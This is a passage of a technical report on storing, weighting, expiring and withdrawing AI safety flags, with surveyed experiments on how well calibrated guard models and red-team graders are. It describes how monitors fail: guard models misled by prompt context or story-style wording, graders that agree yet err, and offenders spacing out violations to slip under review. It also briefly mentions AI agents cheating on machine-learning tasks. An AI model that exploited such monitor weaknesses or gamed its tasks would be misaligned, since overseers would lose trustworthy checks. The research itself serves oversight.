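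The example comes from Trio, a database system designed at Stanford University to manage data, its accuracy and its lineage together (Widom, *Trio*). Trio ran the query first, in whatever order was fastest, and stored the lineage of each result. It calculated confidence from the lineage afterwards, and only for the results where someone wanted it. For Hank, the lineage is "his car, and either Amy's sighting or Betty's", which gives a confidence of 0.528 whichever order the query used.

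Trio could also store alternatives that exclude each other. For example, it could record that Amy saw either a Mazda or a Toyota, and lineage prevented any result from relying on both. If an upload from a shared computer might have come from a parent or a child, a moderation database could use this method to hold a flag against each, with confidences that add up to at most 1, without ever treating both as the uploader.

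Trio is no longer practical. According to *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025), it runs only on obsolete versions of PostgreSQL and can't compute the probability of an arbitrary result. Like Trio, the ProvSQL system also computes provenance and probability in separate steps. *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases* (Senellart, 2017) explains that the provenance of an ordinary query takes polynomial time to compute, and that the hard part is turning it into a probability.

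### Which probabilities are hard to compute

The direct method is to list every combination of right and wrong flags, keep those in which the decision still has support, and add up their probabilities. Four flags have 16 combinations, but forty have about 1.1 trillion. In general the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

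Many cases are easy, though. If each variable appears only once, as in c1·c2 + h·r, the computer can work through the expression in a single pass. Otherwise it can try to rewrite the expression to meet two conditions that ProvSQL's *probability evaluation* gives for simple arithmetic: the parts of every "and" share no variables, so their probabilities multiply, and the parts of every "or" can't both be true, so their probabilities add. For the example account, the second part of the "or" becomes "h and r, but not both c1 and c2", and the sum is 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.45, which is again about 0.68. However, the rewritten expression can be exponentially longer than the original.

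The form of the query also affects how hard it is to evaluate. *The Dichotomy of Conjunctive Queries on Probabilistic Structures* proves that every query made only of "and" conditions is either solvable in polynomial time or #P-complete. For queries that use each table once, *The Dichotomy of Evaluating Homomorphism-Closed Queries on Probabilistic Graphs* (2019) credits Dalvi and Suciu with a simple test for which case applies, namely whether the query is hierarchical. A query is hierarchical if, for any two of its unknowns, either no table mentions both or every table that mentions one of them also mentions the other.

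In the query "Did any flagged account upload a flagged file?", the unknown account appears in the tables of account flags and uploads, and the unknown file appears in the tables of uploads and file flags. The query is hard because these two sets of tables overlap but neither contains the other. If the query names one account, only the file is unknown and the query becomes easy. A company can therefore often compute the exact confidence behind one user's restriction, even when it can't do so for the same question about the whole platform.

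Rules that count flags are also easier to evaluate than you would expect from their polynomials. If the flags are independent, ProvSQL can evaluate "at least ten flags out of a hundred" in roughly a thousand steps. It goes through the flags one at a time, updating the probability that zero, one, two and so on up to ten of the flags so far are correct.

When an exact answer would take too long, the program can estimate it by drawing random combinations of right and wrong flags and counting how often the decision has support. About 18,000 draws are enough to get within 0.01 of the true probability 95% of the time, however many flags there are. An error of 0.01 is too large for a decision whose true probability is 0.001, so ProvSQL also offers methods that limit the error as a percentage of the true probability. In *Oblivious Bounds on the Probability of Boolean Functions*, Gatterbauer and Suciu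 (2014) get upper and lower bounds by treating repeated appearances of a variable as independent and adjusting their probabilities. The mistaken 0.88 for the two classifier flags is still a valid upper bound on the true 0.775.

### False precision

This arithmetic can make guesses look like measurements. A reviewer who sees "0.68" on a screen may assume it was measured, when the inputs may be rough estimates from a few dozen checked flags. If each of the four inputs could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.82, even assuming the flags are independent. If the company knows nothing about how the flags depend on one another, the original inputs are consistent with any answer from 0.4 to 1.

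One response is to report the range of possible probabilities. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Praline that does this. Users enter the input probabilities and what they know about the dependence between inputs, and Praline finds the lowest and highest answers consistent with that information. In an invented medical example, assuming independence put a patient's risk of heart disease at 0.07%, when the correct range was 1.5% to 2.1%. In the restriction example, suppose the company is unsure only about how c1 and c2 are related. The probability that both are right is then between 0.3 and 0.6, which puts the overall figure between 0.615 and 0.78. If company policy requires 0.6, the whole range meets the requirement. If it requires 0.7, only part of the range does, so a person should review the case.

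Another option is to use coarse bands such as low, medium and high. ProvSQL's *Semiring Evaluation* describes a semiring for ordered levels, in which flags used together take the lowest level among them and alternatives take the highest. With c1, c2 and h at medium and r at high, the restriction comes out at medium. The calculation is always easy because it only takes lowest and highest levels. Rounding the input probabilities would not be enough to make it easy. Kenig and Suciu (2020) prove in *A Dichotomy for the Generalized Model Counting Problem* that hard queries built from "and" and "or" stay hard even if every input probability is 0, ½ or 1.

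Several grounds in the same band also don't add up to a higher band. If ten independent grounds each have a 0.3 probability of being sound, there is about a 97% chance that at least one is, but the decision they support is still rated low confidence. This protects users when the grounds share a source that nobody has noticed, but it discards real evidence when they don't.

A company that has never measured a detector's precision can store "unknown" instead of inventing a number. The same semiring works with the levels false, unknown and true. If c1 is unknown and the other three flags are confirmed, the restriction is still true, because h and r are enough. If the company later withdraws h, the restriction becomes unknown, and somebody has to check c1 before the company can rely on the restriction.

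## How flags can expire, lose weight or be withdrawn

Confidence describes a flag at the time a detector or reviewer raises it, so the company also has to decide how long the flag should count and what to do if it proves wrong.

### Why flags lose force

One reason to let flags expire or lose weight is that evidence gets old. If a user asked for help with malware in March, the flag on that message stays correct, but it becomes weaker evidence of what the account's owner is likely to do now. The owner may have lost interest, or someone else may now control the account. Nobody knows exactly when such changes happen, so it is reasonable to model the decline in the flag's predictive value as a function of time.

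A company may also replace a classifier release with a more accurate one. If flags expire after 90 days, a flag that the old release raised the day before the switch would count for another 89 days, even if the new release would never have raised it. It would be better for the old release's flags to expire on the day of the switch, which the company knows, unless the new release or a reviewer confirms them. Confirming a flag requires the original message, so a company that has deleted the message must either trust the old flag or drop it.

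A policy change takes effect on a specific date. If a company begins to allow some kind of security research on 1 June, its flags from May were correct under the rule in force at the time. The company could let them stand because the users broke that rule, or let them expire because it no longer considers the conduct harmful. Neither choice requires the flags to lose weight gradually. The expiry field in a flag's record must therefore accept an event as well as a date.

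### What the company believed when it acted

Suppose the example account's first classifier flag, c1, dates from 3 March and expires after 90 days. The company restricts the account on 10 March. On 20 April it discovers a fault in the classifier and withdraws c1. If the company overwrites the flag's status, the table will no longer show that c1 counted when it restricted the account.

A bitemporal database avoids this by keeping two timelines. Valid time is the period when a fact holds, which here means when the flag counts. Transaction time is the period when the database held a particular version of the record. A correction closes the old version and adds a new one.

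| Version | When c1 counts | When the database held this version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March to 1 June | 3 March to 20 April |
| 2 | Never | From 20 April |

An auditor can find out what the company believed when it restricted the account by looking up the version that the database held on 10 March. c1 counted in that version, so staff had grounds to rely on it. The current version records that c1 never counted, so the company should review anything that depended on it. If c1 had merely expired, version 1 would still be current and would show that c1 properly counted until 1 June.

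The two timelines also reveal reasons that a company found only after it acted. If the user uploaded a file on 5 March but the hash match entered the database on 15 March, the match can't have been a reason for imposing the restriction on 10 March, though it may be a reason to keep it. The 2011 version of SQL, the standard database query language, includes commands for keeping both timelines.

### Expiry dates and decay

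With a fixed expiry date, a flag keeps its full weight until that date and then has none. With exponential decay, the weight after t days is

w(t) = w₀ · 2^(−t/H),

where w₀ is the starting weight and H is the half-life, the time it takes for the weight to halve. The table compares a 90-day half-life with a fixed expiry at 180 days, for a flag with a starting weight of 0.7.

| Age of the flag | Weight with decay | Weight with fixed expiry |
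|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 90 days | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 179 days | 0.176 | 0.7 |
| 180 days | 0.175 | 0 |
| 360 days | 0.044 | 0 |

A fixed expiry date is easy to explain to a user, but the flag's weight drops suddenly on that date. Decay avoids the sudden drop, but the weight never reaches zero. Ten 360-day-old flags still have a total weight of 0.44, which is more than that of one 90-day-old flag. The company therefore also needs a cut-off, or a curve that reaches zero on a set date, like the one used by MISP, a platform for sharing information about security threats.

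Decay with a threshold effectively gives a single flag an expiry date that depends on confidence. If a flag stops mattering when its weight falls below 0.3, a flag that starts at 0.7 lasts about 110 days and one that starts at 0.9 lasts about 143. The company could give the user that date. The two methods differ more when flags combine.

Multiplying decayed weights can make a case lose confidence faster than intended. The example rule multiplies the weights of c1 and c2, which start at 0.7 and 0.6, to get 0.42. After 90 days each weight has halved, so the product has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, or 0.105. A case that needs two flags therefore has a half-life of only 45 days. To avoid this, the company can calculate the case's confidence from the original weights and then apply the decay once.

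The system should also store the original confidence and the date, and calculate the weight only when needed. If it overwrote 0.7 with 0.175, a later reader would think the flag had probably been wrong from the start.

### Offenders who wait

If flags lose weight, offenders could wait until their old ones hardly count. A company can calculate how long they would have to wait. Suppose each flag starts at 0.7 with a half-life of 90 days, and the company reviews an account when the total weight reaches 1. If a user receives a flag every T days, the total just after each flag approaches

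0.7 / (1 − 2^(−T/90)).

This stays below 1 if T is more than about 156 days. The user can therefore avoid review indefinitely by receiving no more than one flag about every five months. If the detector catches only half of the violations, the user can commit about two in that time.

For spam, that would be a success, because a spammer who sends a few messages a year does little damage. But a few answers a year might be enough for someone seeking help with a biological weapon, so severe flags should decay more slowly. With a half-life of 720 days, the same user would have to wait about 1,250 days between flags, or nearly three and a half years. For the gravest violations, a company may want to act on the first flag.

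Lowering a flag's weight doesn't require deleting its record. A reviewer who opens the account after a new flag can still see the old ones, and a series of violations spaced just far enough apart to avoid review is suspicious in itself.

The company can also renew an old flag when new evidence arrives, for example by restoring its weight from 0.175 to 0.7. This is risky if the new evidence is another flag from the same detector. A novelist who writes about poisonings might trigger the same false positive every month, and each new flag would restore the weight of the earlier ones. It would be safer to renew a flag only when a reviewer or an independent detector confirms the new evidence. The company should also record which flag caused the renewal, so that withdrawing the new flag returns the old one to its reduced weight.

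### Withdrawal and truth maintenance

One way to withdraw a flag is to set its variable to 0 in a provenance polynomial. Decades earlier, AI researchers had developed another way to revise conclusions, for programs that reason from assumptions that may turn out to be false.

Doyle built such a program in 1979, one of a family known as truth maintenance systems or reason maintenance systems. For each conclusion it draws, the program stores a justification that lists the facts it used. It marks each fact or conclusion "in" if it currently treats it as true and "out" if it doesn't. When a fact goes out, the program follows the stored justifications to every conclusion that used it. A conclusion stays in if it has another justification whose facts are all in. Otherwise it goes out too, and the program checks whatever depended on it.

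The restriction on the example account would have two justifications, one listing c1 and c2 and the other listing h and r, so the system would lift it only when both have failed. The system keeps the justifications after they fail, so if the company reinstates h, the restriction returns without anyone rerunning the rule.

"Out" means only that the system has no current reason to believe something. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) warns against confusing this with believing the opposite. Withdrawing c1 doesn't establish that the message was harmless, and a company that used withdrawn flags as examples of safe content would make this mistake.

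A system like Doyle's holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To compare a company's view of a case with an appellant's, it would have to switch between them and update every affected conclusion. De Kleer's version labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that are enough to support it. The label for the restriction contains two sets, {c1, c2} and {h, r}. Database theory calls these sets minimal witnesses.

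Checking a conclusion then only requires comparing sets. If the company accepts c2, h and r, the restriction has support because the company accepts both flags in {h, r}. If an appeal panel accepts only c2 and r, neither set is complete, so the restriction has no support in the panel's view. Both views can coexist without anyone retracting anything. Like polynomials, however, labels can become very long for rules that count flags.

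This version also handles contradictions, which are bound to arise in a large collection of automated flags. One detector may indicate that an account's owner sent certain messages, while another indicates that a thief controlled the account at the time. The system records these two claims as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all be true, and removes support from any conclusion that needs both, but not from conclusions that need only one.

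de Kleer had used similar reasoning to find faults in electronic circuits. His program assumed that each component worked and predicted what the circuit would do. If the predictions conflicted with the measurements, at least one of the components behind them had to be faulty. A company could treat "this classifier release works" as an assumption in the same way. If reviewers keep rejecting flags from one release, the conflict points to a fault in the release, the policy text it used, or the reviewers' own judgement.

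### Delete and rederive

Many companies will store a list of restricted accounts without the reasons for each entry. They can still withdraw flags correctly if they have kept the flags and the rules. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) describes two ways to update stored query results when the underlying data changes.

The simpler one counts the derivations of each result and removes the result when its count reaches zero. The example account starts with a count of 2, which falls to 1 when the company withdraws c1 and to 0 when it withdraws h.

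Counting fails when decisions support each other, as they can under the rule about shared payment cards. Suppose a second account shares a card with the example account. Each restriction is now a reason for the other, so the second account has a count of 1 and the example account's count rises to 3. After the company withdraws c1 and h, each account still has a count of 1, so both stay restricted even though no flag supports them.

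The other method, delete-and-rederive, deletes too much and then restores what still has support. The table applies it to the same two accounts.

| Step | The company withdraws c1 | It later withdraws h |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything that depended on the flag | Both restrictions go | Both restrictions go |
| Restore whatever the remaining records support | h and r restore the example account's restriction | Nothing restores either restriction |
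| Recompute the consequences | The shared card restores the second account's restriction | There are none |
| Result | Both accounts stay restricted | Both accounts are free |

The company should act only on the final result. If its software reacted to each step, it would briefly unlock both accounts when c1 was withdrawn and might notify their owners that the restriction was over.

After records are withdrawn, checking which decisions to restore can take far more work than making those decisions did. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) gives an example, restated here with accounts and cards. One account used 10,000 cards, and 10,000 other accounts each used one of those cards. A rule links any two accounts that used the same card, and finding the links takes tens of thousands of steps. If the company then withdraws the other accounts' card records,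 the software has to check whether each deleted link has some other basis. It may search all 10,000 cards for each link, which takes about 100 million steps in total. Hu and colleagues avoid much of this work by combining delete-and-rederive with counting, which often made updates significantly faster in their tests.

Large withdrawals are another weak point. According to *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023), delete-and-rederive could take significantly more work than starting again if more than a tenth of the underlying facts disappear at once. The paper calls this not very realistic, but it is quite realistic for safety flags, since one faulty detector may have raised most of them. The company should then discard the stored decisions and rerun the rules on the remaining flags.

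Gupta and colleagues note that delete-and-rederive also works when the rule itself changes. A company can therefore use it after changing its policy. Rules with time windows, such as "two flags within 90 days", need an extension. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations*, for a language their group uses to detect faults in power transformers. One rule in this language raises an alarm if the levels of two gases have each passed a limit at some point in the last ten minutes. The extension was often much faster than recomputing everything, especially after small changes.

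All of this depends on the company still having its records. If it has deleted h under a retention schedule, the software can't use h to restore a restriction that was justified.

### What a database can't undo

A company can reverse even a long series of edits to its database. Bourhis and colleagues showed that the provenance needed for this can stay roughly proportional to the size of the data and the number of edits, whereas with a simple method it could grow exponentially. But reversing the edits does not undo what people have already done in response to the flag. The company can send the police a correction, but officers may have searched the user's home. It can reopen an account, but the user may have missed a deadline while locked out. It can restore deleted training data only if it kept a protected copy.

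A company should therefore require stronger evidence for actions it can't reverse. A temporary restriction might rest on two classifier flags, while a police referral should usually wait until a person has examined the evidence. The record of each decision should also list everyone outside the company who received the flag. Without that list, the company can withdraw the flag from its own tables but can't tell the recipients that it was wrong.

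### What machine unlearning can repair

A classifier may have learned from a wrong flag as if it were a correct label, or a reward model may have learned from it to penalise a harmless answer. The flag may also have led the company to delete useful data before training. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. It can't make up for deleted data, because the model never saw that data and still needs to learn from it.

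Even where unlearning applies, deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Training spreads each example's effect across the model's numerical weights, where nobody can cleanly locate it. The reliable way to remove an example is to train a new model without it. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), methods that guarantee the same result are computationally infeasible for large language models. One such method splits the training data into parts and saves intermediate versions of the model, so that only some of the training has to be repeated, but this still takes too much computation at that scale.

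Small classifiers are easier to repair. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) trained image classifiers on partly mislabelled photographs and compared five unlearning methods with full retraining. Their test most like false safety flags used mistakes that depended on what was in the picture, because a safety classifier also tends to make the same mistake on similar content. One of the best methods gave each mislabelled picture a random label and trained the model for a few more rounds. When half the labels in a 100-category collection were wrong, this method came within about three percentage points of the accuracy of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10. On 310,009 food photographs with naturally occurring errors, it came within 1.09 points and took 41 minutes instead of 422, though the researchers ran that test only once.

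Removing bad examples can also make a classifier worse. In another test, de Santana and Cordeiro replaced 60% of the training pictures with arbitrarily labelled pictures that fitted none of the categories. The classifier scored 95.11% with these pictures and 90.98% after retraining without them. It had apparently learned something useful about images from them despite their labels. A company that withdraws thousands of flags should therefore consider checking the items and correcting their labels before dropping them from the training set.

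To repair a model, the company also has to know which examples were bad. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods for removing the effects of corrupted data get rapidly worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of it. Retraining has the same weakness, because undetected errors stay in the training set. Provenance records would show which flags came from a faulty release, but someone would still have to determine which of those flags were wrong.

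If the original data is gone, a developer can try the method proposed in *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025). The developer collects a small set of examples with the same kind of error and briefly trains the faulty model on them, which makes the fault worse. The developer then measures how this training changed the weights and moves the faulty model's original weights in the opposite direction.

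Penalties during training are harder to reverse because they pass through two models. The reward model learns from judgements about which answers are better, and the language model learns from the reward model's scores. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes first adjusting the reward model to reduce the influence of the judgements behind a bad output, then training the language model further with the corrected rewards. Without that further training, withdrawing a flag from the reward model's training data would not change the language model's behaviour.

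Such repairs may not last. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines how further training on harmless material can bring back what a model had supposedly unlearned. This is a serious problem for a company that updates its models often.

It is also hard to prove that unlearning worked. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on language models in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*. No method met all four of their criteria: forget the requested data, preserve other abilities, hide from outsiders which data was removed, and let the developer show that the removal took place. To measure the last property, they compared the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to a given answer. The gap should be large for removed data and small for everything else.

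Their remedy improves this measure, but the improvement is weak evidence of removal. Where a method scores poorly, they train the altered model directly to widen the gap. They then generate answers with the original model and reject any that the comparison links to the removed data. By Bogen and colleagues' distinction, this suppresses outputs and doesn't remove the data's influence, because the original model still produces the answers. The company can test a withdrawn safety flag more directly by running the repaired classifier on the items it had wrongly flagged, and on new ones like them, and counting how many it still flags.

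## Experiments on how accurate and well calibrated automated flags are

The calculations for the example account assumed that the first classifier flag was correct with probability 0.7. A company can use a number like that only if its detectors are well calibrated, or if it knows how to correct them. Researchers have tested calibration mostly on guard models, which are language models trained to label a user's prompt or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe. Other experiments test models that grade red-team attacks by whether they drew out a harmful answer.

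### How far off guard models' confidence is

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts a model's verdicts into bins by confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are correct. ECE is the average gap, with fuller bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n(b) is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total, acc(b) is the share that are correct, and conf(b) is the average confidence.

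Suppose a guard model gives 100 verdicts. In 80 of them its confidence averages 0.95, but 68 (85%) are correct. In the other 20 its confidence averages 0.65, and 12 (60%) are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, or 9%. ECE covers "safe" verdicts as well as flags.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models across 12 datasets. The best average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge), and the worst averages were about 28%. Most of the error was overconfidence. A model could classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard scored 92.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of violations caught, but its ECE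 was 34.9%.

Newer models are somewhat better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models on seven datasets and found average ECEs from 8.75% to 25.77%. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest error. It hides parts of a text and tests whether they are easier to reconstruct assuming the text is safe or assuming it is unsafe.

These figures depend heavily on how the researchers ran the model. On a dataset released by OpenAI, Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard model, while *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5% for the same model. The F1 scores also differ, so the set-ups can't have been identical. Lek and colleagues used the model's "strict" mode, which may explain part of the gap. A company therefore can't apply a published calibration figure to its own installation.

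Calibration also gets worse when content is in an unfamiliar format. Pham and colleagues tested guard models on records of AI agents' actions and on two sets of cases with custom policies. Every publicly available guard model had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30% on at least one of these three datasets. The small Qwen3Guard model had an F1 score of 85.2 on one set of ordinary prompts and 9.8 on the agent records.

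No comparable figures exist for the detectors that the largest AI developers run. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities. Pham and colleagues included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but couldn't calculate ECE for them because the companies' interfaces didn't return the necessary probabilities.

### What corrections achieve

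The simplest correction is temperature scaling. A guard model computes one number for "safe" and another for "unsafe", and the difference between them determines its confidence. Temperature scaling divides both numbers by a constant, T, before the confidence is calculated. If the difference is 4, the model's confidence is 98%. With T = 2, the difference becomes 2 and confidence falls to 88%. Scaling changes neither the verdict nor the order in which the model ranks items, so it can't make a detector more accurate. It does change which items pass a fixed confidence threshold, such as 95%.

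Choosing the temperature T requires labelled examples, and the same value applies to every kind of content. Liu and colleagues chose T on one small dataset and used it on the rest. No model's average ECE fell by more than 3.3 percentage points, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the model a blank input, measures how far it leans towards "safe" or "unsafe", and corrects for that. This improved most of the models' calibration on prompts, but it raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

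Pham and colleagues did better by building calibration into training. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and agent records, and penalized their model for being more confident about one version than its results on the other versions justified. On the three unfamiliar tests, average ECE was 7.9%, compared with 18.5% for temperature scaling and 30.0% with no calibration method. The calibrated model could decide 73% to 78% of cases itself, up from 34% to 42% without calibration, and pass the rest to a reviewer or a stronger model. The training cases were synthetic, so results on real agent records could be worse.

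Some detectors' scores vary too little for recalibration to help much. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that scaling one guard model's scores with a single temperature cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. A second model, which reasoned before giving its verdict, put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When the researchers capped false positives at 1%, this model kept about a tenth of its ability to catch violations. A company that stored its scores as confidences would record nearly every flag as certain.

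### Flags on the wrong part of a conversation

A guard model may flag a safe response because the prompt is unsafe. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged the responses 42 percentage points more often with the unsafe prompts, and WildGuard flagged them 31 points more often. The flag rates of two models that use separate instructions for prompts and responses barely changed. This error could harm training if a developer penalizes a model for correctly refusing a dangerous request.

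Alarming words can also cause false flags. WildGuard flagged 23% of a collection of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito", and Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%. The worst model, a small version of Granite Guardian, flagged 72%.

### Graders compared with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four red-team graders with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of attacks against four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the graders were right only slightly more than half the time. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this. With outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, one grader ranked a random harmful output above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

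*GuidedBench* (2025) found much better results. Two experts labelled 700 randomly chosen results of similar attacks, and three graders agreed with the experts 88.5% to 97.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 93.4% of the time.

The difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the outputs. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only outputs that another grader had already called harmful. That removed the obvious refusals, and the first grader had already misjudged every harmless output that remained. This makes the test harder than one on a random sample, which contains many easy cases. It is also closer to what happens when a company uses a second model to check the first model's flags, so the company shouldn't assume that the second model will be as accurate as its published score. It is unclear how often the first grader was right, because the study reports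 1,437 harmful outputs and gives their share as 78%, when 1,437 is 22% of the total.

Agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used two graders to decide whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks, and the graders agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 mostly difficult cases with clear human labels, each grader matched the human label 19 times (76%). When the two graders agreed, they matched it in 18 of 23 cases (78%), hardly better than either grader alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests on which graders were almost unanimous and usually wrong. A company therefore shouldn't treat two matching verdicts as independent.

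Accuracy and calibration also vary with the model that wrote the answer. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports especially low agreement between people and a GPT grader on outputs from DeepSeek and Qwen3. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the original Llama Guard had an expected calibration error of 10.5% on attack responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar.

### Wording and format

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in different styles. People gave the new versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals. But when the responses read like stories, the share of harmful ones that one grader missed rose from 12% to 36%, an increase of 12 misses out of 50. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer but raised more false alarms.

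A grader's verdicts can depend heavily on its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm and gave them all to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The grader called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the instructions. Rewording the instructions while keeping their structure and style changed the figure by as much as 20.1 points. Verdicts varied most on copyright and not at all on harassment. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which instructions gave the most accurate results.

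That experiment can't separate the effect of wording from a model's tendency to give different answers to the same question. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured both in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave four small models a safety policy and records of AI agents' actions, and ran each question three times. Repeat runs disagreed in 0.7% to 6.8% of comparisons, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. They then reworded the policy, and three human annotators checked that the meaning was the same. Moving the exceptions to the start of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal disagreement between runs.

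Rewording caused no extra verdict changes in a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its repeat runs still disagreed 6.3% of the time. Real changes in policy had a far bigger effect. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

### New versions of the same grader

Upgrading a grader can change its verdicts even if the instructions stay the same. The best evidence comes from outside safety, in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), which had AI models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The share of papers rated above the acceptance line fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, released seven months apart, and by 53 points between two Gemini models. Rerunning the same version moved at most five of about two dozen papers across the line.

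In one of Guo's tests, the two Opus versions ranked 57 papers in a fairly similar order (a correlation of 0.73), but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points, so the same score meant something different in each version. Telling both versions to accept about 30% of papers didn't close the gap, which was 79 points in that test.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay grading and found that all five changed how strict the grades were, but newer versions were not consistently stricter or more lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three upgrades on research proposals and found that between 37% and 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% changed. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only those would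 not have noticed the fault.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests with safety graders. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested three successive versions of Llama Guard. From version to version, ECE fell from 68.1% to 30.3% and then 8.8% on one set of harmful prompts, but rose from 9.0% to 13.7% and then 13.9% on OpenAI's dataset. A correction fitted to one version could therefore make the next version's calibration worse.

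Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls on a fixed set of items before a new grader goes into use. If all the scores have moved in the same direction, the developer recalibrates. If the order has changed, the developer has to grade the items again, and if the scores have bunched together, the developer shouldn't use the new grader. For a table of flags, a changed order is the hardest to handle, because the company needs the original content to grade the items again.

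A change in the flag rate can also mean that users or the monitored model have changed. A fixed test set helps separate these explanations. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a statistical method for deciding whether the system or its grader has drifted.

### What a flag record must store

If a detector follows written instructions, people can interpret its flags later only if the record includes the model's dated version and settings, the policy text, the rest of the instructions, and the rule that turned the model's reply into a verdict. The rule matters when replies are malformed. Weng and colleagues had to drop 55 of 300 items for one model for this reason. If a company's software treats unreadable replies as unsafe, some of its flags will come from formatting errors.

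The record should also show whether the detector judged a prompt, a response or an agent's actions, and in what language. If the company ran the detector several times, it should keep every verdict, because a two-to-one vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous vote of three. The record should include the raw score, the confidence, any correction used to convert the score into the confidence, such as a temperature, and a reference to the labelled sample used to fit that correction. Most of this information is the same for thousands of flags, so the company can store it once and link each flag to it.

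Provenance details should stay out of the text that the grader reads, including the policy prompt, because they could create false flags. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe.

### How accuracy changes over time

Most of these experiments show what happens when the content changes, but not how quickly it changes in practice. When the language changes, even the size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as graders of about 315 responses in each of ten languages. They labelled 305 and 307 responses safe in English, but 88 and 111 in Swahili. The graders disagreed more in Swahili, but the comparison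 doesn't show which was right.

The studies that follow detectors over time come from other fields. *DRIFT* (2026) used one year's data to train detectors of web addresses generated by malicious software, then tested them on later years, up to 2025. The detectors missed a sharply higher share as the gap grew, and yearly retraining helped only briefly. *Drift Happens* (2026) compared types of classifier on three collections of dated material and found that the features that made a model accurate in its own period were the first to fail later. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security benchmarks lack usable dates, and that a single snapshot can't show drift however a researcher divides it. The guard-model tests above also use fixed collections.

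Studies of drift measure a detector's accuracy on new content, so even a good one wouldn't show how fast a stored flag goes out of date. No study appears to have measured how quickly a correct flag loses its value as evidence about an account, so decay rates, including the 90-day half-life used in earlier examples, have no direct experimental basis.

A company could use its own data to measure how well flags of different ages predict further violations. It would take accounts with a confirmed flag 30, 90, 180 or 360 days old, count how many commit another confirmed violation in the following month, and compare them with similar accounts that have no flags. It would have to allow for accounts it had already banned, since they could not offend again. Training data has no future behaviour to predict, so for flags on that data the company could instead check how many old flags the current policy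 and detector would still support.

### What benchmarks can't show

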